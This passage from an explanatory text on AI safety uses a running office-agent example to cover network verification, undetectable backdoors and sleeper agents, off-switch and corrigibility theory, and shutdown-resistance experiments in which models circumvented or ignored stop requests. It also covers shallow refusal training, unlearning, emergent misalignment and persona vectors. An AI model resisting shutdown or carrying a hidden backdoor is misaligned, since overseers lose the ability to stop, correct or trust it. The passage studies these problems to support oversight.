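2. Adding these ranges puts the score between 0 and 1. That includes scores above 0.6, so it proves nothing yet. The range is too wide because it allows *a* and *b* to be 0.5 at the same time, which no value of *x* can produce.
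3. Split the problem at *x* = 0.5. If *x* is at least 0.5, then *b* is 0 and the score is at most 0.5. If *x* is below 0.5, then *a* is 0 and the score is again at most 0.5.
4. These two cases cover every possible *x*, so the network never complains.

Calculating the ranges is called bound propagation, and splitting the problem when the ranges are too wide is called branch and bound. Bound propagation alone never passes a network that breaks the rule, but it may fail to pass one that obeys it. Splitting makes the ranges more precise but creates more cases. Each ReLU node can be active or inactive, so a network with *n* nodes may need 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

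Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying such properties is NP-complete. If a network breaks a rule, someone who has the offending input can quickly confirm this by running the network. Finding such an input can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, a puzzle with many yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three things to be true. A ReLU node can express such a condition, where each *q* is 1 if true and 0 if false:

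*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

If all three are false, *y* is 0, and if at least one is true, *y* is 1. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any 3-SAT puzzle into a network this way, so a method that could quickly verify every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Like Rice's theorem, the result concerns methods that must work in every case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

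### Advice for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested their method on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The system had used a table of more than two gigabytes, which engineers worried was too large for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. It could advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

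Engineers had tested collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between those they had tried. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for any input that makes the network break a given rule. It splits a node into separate cases only when other steps haven't resolved it, and after it had split about 10% of the nodes, the rest often needed no splitting.

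| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If it is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit (lower is better) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
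| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the network never advises a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested |
| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

The proofs for the rule about a distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing. The last failure listed confirmed a mismatch between the network and the original table. Engineers had also seen this mismatch in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the rule needed correcting rather than the networks.

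The proofs do not show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues hoped to establish that by combining their method with other work. Reluplex also used rounded numbers to save time. It checked that the rounding errors stayed small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not strictly guarantee a correct result.

### What current tools can prove

Verifiers have improved since then, and their developers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools in the latest round. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, along with much larger ones such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million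 weights.

Those 138 million weights can make the tools seem more capable than they are, because the properties they check are narrow. In a typical problem, a tool must prove that the classifier gives the same label to one image and to every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount. A proof about one picture of a cat doesn't cover another picture. The tools also fail to solve some problems within the time limit, and the organisers allow at most six hours for all the problems in a benchmark.

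Even deciding which tool is right can be difficult. Verifiers often treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers stopped letting such borderline counterexamples overturn another tool's proof.

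Some tools go beyond this kind of problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how CORA can also analyse a network in a loop with its surroundings, such as one that drives a car and must keep a safe distance for a certain time. Another tool, NNV, has a method that handles large networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Ladner and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

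Language models are larger still, with billions of weights, but size isn't the only obstacle. A small change to an image is easy to define, for instance by limiting how much each pixel's brightness may change. Nobody has an equally good definition for sentences. "I will send the figures" and "I won't send the figures" differ by one word but call for different responses. The correct output is just as hard to specify, for the same reasons that fair treatment of colleagues is.

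Priya's company could more realistically verify a small network with a few numerical inputs, such as one that decides which invoices need a manager's approval. It could prove that the network sends every invoice above $10,000 to a manager. The proof would not cover the language model that writes the accompanying message.

### Undetectable backdoors

A company that buys a model has another problem, because whoever trained it may have planted a backdoor. This is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about classifiers:

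- A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any such model so that nobody can detect it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- For certain training methods that use random features, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who can inspect the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The trainer can do this while using the prescribed method and data, by controlling only the random numbers used in training.

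Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a feasible time. "Undetectable" therefore means that no feasible method would find the backdoor, although someone with unlimited computing power could still find it by trying every input.

The result about hidden backdoors in fully visible models also limits verifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no feasible method can distinguish the clean version of such a model from the version with a backdoor. A fast verifier that could prove the clean version has no backdoor would distinguish them, because no such proof exists for the other version. For these models, a fast verifier must therefore usually fail to prove that there is no backdoor, even when the model is clean.

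The probe that recognised Anthropic's sleeper agents doesn't contradict this. Anthropic had not used cryptography to hide the backdoor, and the probe was tested on requests that contained the signal. The proof for fully visible models also doesn't cover the usual way of training large language models. But the result for outside observers still shows that a buyer can't rule out a backdoor through tests alone, however many the model passes.

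Priya's company would need to know who trained the model and how far to trust them. The company can also limit the damage without finding the backdoor. If the agent has no permission to lock accounts, a secret signal in a message can't make it lock Tom out.

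## Stopping an agent, blocking a behaviour and removing its cause

Withholding a permission limits what Priya's agent can do to Tom, but the agent may still tend to treat him as an enemy. The tendency will show again as soon as someone restores the permission or the agent finds another way to exclude him. "Switching off" can mean three different things:

| What people do | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
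|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | Everything the agent is doing | The weights, other copies of the agent, and the effects of what it has already done |
| Block an output or action | One way of doing harm | The disposition, and any other way of acting on it |
| Remove the disposition | The tendency itself | The rest of the agent, if the change is precise enough |

Halting the agent is the quickest of the three, but if Priya halts it on Thursday and restarts it on Friday with the same weights and the same notes about Tom, it will probably resume the quarrel. Halting can also do damage, for instance if the agent has promised to pay a supplier by noon and is stopped at eleven.

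### The off-switch game

Halting an agent is usually easy today, because the control program only has to stop calling the model. It becomes harder if the agent can edit the control program, start copies of itself or persuade its operator not to stop it. An agent could try these things without a survival instinct, because being stopped would keep it from finishing its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

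In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the agent wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and can take it at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

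Suppose Priya's agent plans to delete orders that look like duplicates. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the deletion is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10, because some of the orders may be genuine. Switching the agent off is worth 0. If Priya judges correctly, she allows the deletion only when it is worth +10.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Deferring to Priya: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

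Deferring is better by 4, the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to someone who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could either help or do harm.

The result weakens when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They model people who err at random, but the same calculation can be extended to an enemy. Suppose the agent gives probability *h* to the person at the switch being hostile, meaning that she would block the deletion if it were good and allow it if it were bad. Deferring to such a person is worth 0.4 × (−10) = −4, so the overall value of deferring is

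(1 − *h*) × 6 + *h* × (−4) = 6 − 10*h*

This is more than the 2 points for acting at once only while *h* is below 0.4. In the example of the vanishing rows, the agents reached different probabilities that Tom was hostile. If they held the same suspicions about whoever controls the switch, they would choose as follows:

| Agent | Probability of hostility | Value of deferring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
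| Considers conflicting orders | 4.6% | 5.5 | Defers |
| Never considers them | 53% | 0.7 | Bypasses the switch |
| Never considers them, after a second period | 99% | −3.9 | Bypasses the switch |

Paranoia makes halting a less reliable remedy, because the agent that most needs to be halted also has the strongest reason to prevent it and may see the attempt as further proof of hostility.

Overconfidence makes this worse. If the agent thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*h*, so it defers only when *h* is below 1 − *p*. An agent that is 99% sure of its plan will bypass Priya if it thinks there is even a 2% chance that she is hostile. The sensible agent, which puts that chance at 4.6%, would also bypass her if it were 99% sure. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible,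 because an agent that has no idea what Priya wants is useless to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this trade-off even without hostility, and found that it was sharper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that private information can also give an agent a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. Suppose the agent has read a supplier's mail confirming that the orders are duplicates. Priya hasn't seen it, and on her evidence the deletion looks harmful, so she would stop it. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting is worth 10. In an office, the agent could forward the mail to her, and designers should make that easier than acting alone. But the same paper proves that an agent can sometimes have a reason to defer less when the human knows more, so sharing information isn't always a remedy.

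### Corrigibility

An agent in the off-switch game accepts a halt only if its own calculation favours doing so. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had set a stricter standard. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
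- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

One way to achieve this is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the reward is too small or too large. For example, suppose that finishing the sales table is worth 10 points to the agent and that Priya is 50% likely to press the button. For 1 point of effort, the agent can either make sure that she doesn't press it, perhaps by hiding its mistakes, or make sure that she does, perhaps by misbehaving.

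| Reward for being shut down | Leave Priya alone | Make sure she doesn't press | Make sure she presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **9** | 1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |

The agent does not interfere with Priya only when being shut down is worth about as much to it as carrying on. The value of carrying on changes with the agent's prospects, so a fixed reward for shutdown soon becomes too high or too low.

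Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making an agent indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the reward for shutdown adjusts automatically so that the agent expects the same reward whether or not someone presses the button. This agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up even a little reward to influence that decision. But Soares and colleagues found two serious problems.

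One problem is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. The adjustment compensates it for whatever it loses in a shutdown, so if it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

The other is that the agent may use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the score is 10, so the adjustment makes a shutdown worth 10 too. The agent now expects 10 instead of 5, although the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

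Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough. In their example, an agent must maximise people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure how. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent avoids this because it treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the person wants. The disagreement is mostly about whether designers can correctly specify how an agent should learn from people. If they get that wrong, the agent will be uncertain about the wrong things and still resist correction.

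*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite design, an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button and stop. The main objection, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that such an agent has a reason to provoke people into stopping it. The paper presents this problem as less serious than Soares and colleagues do. The risk is smallest when the agent can always reach the button itself.

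### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions even if nobody gave it a reason to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, staff shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting indoors, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners wanted the boxes carried in. Another robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

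Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property. It estimates an action's value from the best step that could follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the step that actually follows, even if it was forced, so it learns to rate actions lower if they lead to interruptions. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by using the step the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

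The proofs have conditions that limit their use in an office. They assume the designers have given the agent the correct reward. They also require the button to fail sometimes during learning, with the chance of failure shrinking towards zero, because an agent that people always stop at the same point never explores beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether every learning method can easily be given the property, and they name policy search as an open case. Training language models on scored tasks resembles policy search, since it directly makes successful behaviour more likely.

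This approach is also in tension with the off-switch game, because Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to ignore interruptions when it learns, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want it to treat them as information. The agent should learn nothing if Priya stops it for a reason unrelated to its behaviour, such as rain, but it should learn a good deal if she stops it because it was about to lock Tom out. A safely interruptible agent would need to learn this from something other than the interruption, such as a separate correction to its reward.

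### Do agents really resist?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that these worries rest on stronger assumptions than people realise. Staying switched on helps an agent achieve many goals, but one of its goals may be to respect people's wishes, so it won't necessarily resist being stopped.

Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem that seems to support the worry. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject one of these assumptions, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. He also gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked, to show that a preference for carrying on can coexist with a preference for stopping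 on request.

The dog shows that such an agent is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. In a relevant experiment reported by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt also explained how to comply. Much of the resistance seems to have come from unclear or conflicting instructions. That is reassuring about the models' aims, but instructions in offices are often unclear too, so agents working there might also resist shutdown.

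*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a request to stop into records of programming work. The 63,000 requests covered two sets of test tasks and one set of real conversations with developers. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. The agents failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of test tasks, 3.6% in the other and 1.4% in the real conversations. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, one of the sets.

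On those tasks, the most common reason agents gave for carrying on was that the request looked suspicious. This reason accounted for 38.6% of the refusals, mostly from Qwen, and few of these agents used the signature check. Their stated reasons may not be the real ones, but if they are, most of these agents acted on a suspicion they could have checked, a weakness that a paranoid agent would share.

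Suspicion of a stop request can also be justified. In a separate test without signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid a fake request in files that the agents read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Anthropic's Fable 5 in one. But without signatures, Fable 5 ignored 23% of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, compared with none when it could check them. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. A signature helps an agent to be corrigible without being submissive. In the off-switch game, this means lowering *h* for genuine requests only.

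Some agents confirmed the signature and still carried on. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the refusals came after a successful check. One agent explained that it had finished its repair but not yet submitted it. Priya's company should therefore not rely on the agent's cooperation. The company can ask the agent to stop and tidy up, but the control program should cut the agent off after a minute or so, whatever it answers.

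### Blocking in the first few words

A company can block a behaviour from outside, as Priya's does by withholding permissions. Developers can also train the model to refuse, but this may change the weights only superficially, even though it looks more like removing the disposition.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of small chat models with and without safety training on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained version of Llama 2 began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made the versions without safety training begin their answers with a refusal and let them continue freely.

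| Untrained model | Harmful answers normally | Harmful answers after the opening "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemma | 85.4% | 1.0% |

A model without any safety training looks almost safe if the first few words of a refusal are supplied for it. Text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, and the model had already learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore succeed in tests by changing little more than the opening of a response.

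To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured how much the training had changed the model's probabilities at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for probabilities *p* in the trained model and *q* in the untrained one is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible next tokens. For instance, if the trained model starts with a refusal 96% of the time and the untrained one 10% of the time, the divergence at the opening is

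0.96 ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.90) ≈ 2.05

If, at a later token, one model gives two words probabilities of 50% and 50% and the other gives them 45% and 55%, the divergence is only 0.005. The real models likewise differed a lot at the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

The cause lies in the training examples. People who write example answers don't start to give harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. Training on scored attempts doesn't solve this either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful continuations that need correcting. Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and this extended the effect of training further into the answer.

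*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations show the harm more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer, but this information does not stop the model from writing it. The signal appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn.

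These experiments concern chat answers, which are much shorter than an agent's runs. Training Priya's agent to begin with "I'll ask Tom first" may work well on a fresh task but less well at step 30, when the opening is long past and the context already contains "Tom refuses to cooperate". Testers should therefore start some runs in the middle, with a hostile note about Tom already in the record.

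### Why training can miss a disposition

Training can also leave a behaviour intact because the training examples never trigger it. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained "sleeper agent" models to insert security holes only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If such a model were tested and trained only on 2023 prompts, it would insert no security holes for anyone to find or correct.

The small network that decided whether to complain about a colleague shows why. Its weight for a colleague's refusal was *w*₁ = 0.4. Suppose it also has an input *x*₃, with weight *w*₃ = 4, that is 1 in the last week of the quarter and 0 in other weeks. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if no examples come from that last week, *x*₃ is always 0 and *w*₃ doesn't change. Suppose the trainer stops when *w*₁ has dropped to −3.

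| | Chance of a complaint before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 60% | 5% |
| Last week of the quarter | 99% | 73% |

The company sees the 5% and concludes that the problem is nearly solved. In a language model, the two situations share many weights, so training in one will usually affect the other more than this, but the effect may still not be large enough.

### Do unlearned abilities return?

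Researchers have most closely studied the difference between suppressing and removing something in a model when that thing is an ability, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Unlearning means training a model to lose one ability while keeping its others. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods mostly suppress the ability, and that a few steps of further fine-tuning can bring it back.

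In their clearest experiment, Lee and colleagues tested the best result that unlearning could achieve. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until their outputs were almost the same. Judged by its behaviour, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle did. The same happened with models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

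They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the oracle. Training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. This student relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The two imitators behaved alike, so nobody could have told from their behaviour which one still had Korean stored in its weights.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is *g* × *w*, where *w* represents the stored ability and *g* is a gate that lets it through. At first *g* = 1 and *w* = 10, so the output is 10. Unlearning has to bring the output to 0, and the easiest way is to set *g* to 0, which leaves *w* at 10. A fresh network trained to give an output near 0 never builds up the ability, and might end with both weights at 0.1.

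Now someone trains both networks to produce 10 again. Each step changes *g* by η × (10 − output) × *w*, and changes *w* by the same formula with *g* in place of *w*. With η = 0.005, a single step has these effects:

| Network | Before the step | After the step | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | *g* = 0, *w* = 10 | *g* = 0.5, *w* = 10 | 5 |
| Fresh | *g* = 0.1, *w* = 0.1 | *g* ≈ 0.105, *w* ≈ 0.105 | 0.011 |

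The suppressed network recovers half of its ability at once because the stored weight amplifies each correction to the gate, while the fresh network has to learn almost from scratch. Distillation removes more because it trains the student on the teacher's outputs instead of copying its weights, so an ability that no longer affects those outputs has no obvious way to reach the student.

The method also works without an oracle, which developers seldom have. Lee and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods and then distilled each suppressed model into a fresh network. The new networks relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than the suppressed models did, though the difference was smaller when the unlearning had worked badly. This takes a lot of computing, because it means training a whole new model. A variant that needs less computing damages the suppressed model's weights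 by shrinking them and adding random noise, then repairs the model by distillation. More damage makes the removal more thorough and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the variant matched a model that had never seen the unwanted material, using 60 to 80% as much computing.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing dangerous biological and cyber knowledge from a Google model with two billion weights. The treated model relearned this knowledge more slowly but lost nearly 5% on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled on too little text, about 0.015% of the amount used in the original training.

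Suspicion of colleagues is a disposition, and it may be harder to remove by distillation than an ability such as speaking Korean. A teacher model can easily keep a language out of its outputs by not using it. A suspicious agent, however, may show its suspicion in small ways throughout its work, such as copying managers into messages or describing delays as refusals. If any of this remains in the teacher's outputs, the student will learn it too. Distillation can therefore remove the suspicion only if it has first been suppressed in the teacher.

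### Gone or hidden

Good behaviour after retraining fits both explanations, so Priya's company would need evidence that can tell them apart. The best comparison is with a model that never had the disposition. The disposition is gone if the retrained model is no more inclined to act paranoid than that model is. The retrained model will still be able to act that way, because any language model trained on enough fiction can write the part of a paranoid clerk.

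Relearning speed is the most direct test. Engineers can train copies of the retrained model and the clean model on examples of an agent accusing colleagues without evidence. If the retrained model returns to its old habits after 10 examples and the clean model needs 1,000 to learn them, the disposition was hidden. If both need about 1,000, it has probably gone. The engineers should try several training settings and count the fastest return, as Lee and colleagues did, because one slow attempt may only reflect badly chosen settings.

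They should also test the situations that used to trigger the behaviour and others that the retraining left out, such as the end of the quarter or a run with a hostile note already in the context. The results are stronger evidence if the agent doesn't suspect a test. If a probe of the agent's activations used to detect unfounded suspicion and still does while the agent writes Tom friendly messages, the training has changed the messages but not the suspicion. If the probe finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the suspicion is gone, because the training may have only changed how the model represents it.

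These tests can show that a disposition is still there, but they can't prove that it has gone, and the results on undetectable backdoors rule out a general test that could. Clean models for comparison are also rare. Lee and colleagues could train theirs from scratch because most of their models had only about 100 million weights, whereas Priya's supplier would have to train a large model twice. The supplier could make the comparison with small models instead, to find out whether its retraining method removes suspicion or hides it. In the meantime, Priya's company should leave the account permissions as they are after any retraining, since they protect Tom whether the suspicion is gone or hidden.

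## Changing one trait without changing others

If the supplier of Priya's agent retrains it until it stops suspecting Tom, the agent may end up trusting everyone and pay a forged invoice next month. It may also get worse at adding up sales figures. To tune a deep disposition safely, engineers have to meet five requirements:

1. Find what produces the behaviour, such as certain training examples or a pattern in the activations.
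2. Change it selectively, leaving the agent's other traits and abilities alone.
3. Make the change hold in new situations that differ from the training examples.
4. Make it last through later training, because suppliers keep updating their models.
5. Check the result, both for the trait they meant to change and for everything they meant to keep.

Several methods do well on some of these, but nobody has shown that any method meets all five.

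### Emergent misalignment

Changing only one trait is hard because training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

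Control experiments suggest that the security holes caused the misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and found no broad misalignment after training on secure code. Training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

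The size of the effect varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, in a replication on GPT-4o, misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a general alignment test. It also cites an earlier study that found no effect from fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models.

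Training a model on code alone can also change the advice it gives, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model's tendency to write insecure code is the sum of two weights, *m* + *c*, and its tendency to give harmful advice is *m* + *a*. The weight *m* represents general malice, *c* affects only code, and *a* affects only advice. Training that raises *m* + *c* by 4 will raise *m* and *c* by 2 each, because both contribute equally. The tendency to give harmful advice also rises by 2, although no training example mentioned advice. Raising *c* alone by 4 would have fitted the examples just as well, but nothing in them favours that solution.

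### Finding the cause and reversing it

Wang and colleagues looked for something like *m* in GPT-4o's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction.

1. They ran the same prompts through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning, and measured how much each of 2.1 million features had increased.
2. They picked 1,000 features with large increases and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see whether the model would start to misbehave.
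3. They subtracted the most effective directions from the activations of the misaligned models, to see whether the misbehaviour would stop.

This left ten features. The most powerful, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from the text it first trained on. Training on bad answers then strengthens the imitation, because such a character would give those answers, and the model picks up the character's other habits too.

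The feature also gave an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, whereas the standard test showed misbehaviour only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could easily provoke it. An engineer looking for the source of an agent's occasional suspicion of its colleagues would have a harder job.

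Reversing the effect took very little training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice for the same number of steps lowered the score to 0.5%, although the original fault had nothing to do with health. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

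Such repairs can also hide the misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models behaved well on the usual test questions but misbehaved when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code examples.

Mixing good examples with the bad ones had a similar result. When 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 25% were misaligned when the prompt asked for code formatting. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous recipes, all for fish. When a user complained of boredom, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned if the user was on a fishing trip, and none were if the user was on a road trip.

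These repairs fail in the situations that most resemble the original bad examples. OpenAI's repair with secure code may be more thorough than repair with general conversation because it also covers coding, but its main test used questions about subjects such as health and politics. If Priya's agent learned its suspicion from old complaint letters, testers should include tasks that resemble those letters.

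### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a more direct way to find and change a trait, called a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) shows how it works for the trait "evil":

1. The model answers a set of questions under an instruction such as "You are an evil assistant", and answers them again under "You are a helpful assistant".
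2. A second model scores each answer for the trait. Researchers keep a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
3. They average the activations for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector, *v*.
4. To weaken the trait, they replace the activations *h* at one layer with *h* − α*v* while the model writes, where α sets the strength. Adding α*v* strengthens the trait.

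Suppose an agent has only two activations. They average (0.8, 0.5) in suspicious answers and (0.2, 0.3) in fair ones, so *v* = (0.6, 0.2). If the activations are (0.9, 0.6) when the agent reads Tom's message, steering with α = 1 changes them to (0.3, 0.4).

Suppose that the agent's wariness of fraud depends on the sum of its two activations. Steering has lowered the sum from 1.5 to 0.7, so the agent is now easier to cheat. More generally, if another trait depends on the activations through a direction *f*, steering changes it by −α(*f* · *v*), where *f* · *v* means multiplying the matching numbers in *f* and *v* and adding the results. The other trait stays the same only if *f* · *v* is zero, which means the two directions are at right angles.

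Persona vectors can also help predict how training will change a trait. Engineers measure how far the answers in a training set lie along *v* and do the same for the answers the model would give by itself. If the training answers lie further along, the trait will probably grow, and the engineers can remove the worst examples before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give some independent support for predicting the effects of training in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found that a model's activations on test questions before a narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards.

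Subtracting *v* from a finished model doesn't change its weights, so developers have to keep subtracting it for as long as the model runs. The alternative is preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If matching the training answers requires a trait level of 10 and the added vector supplies 8, the weights have to supply only 2, and the model shows the trait at level 2 once the vector is removed. Developers have to know which trait to expect before they start training.

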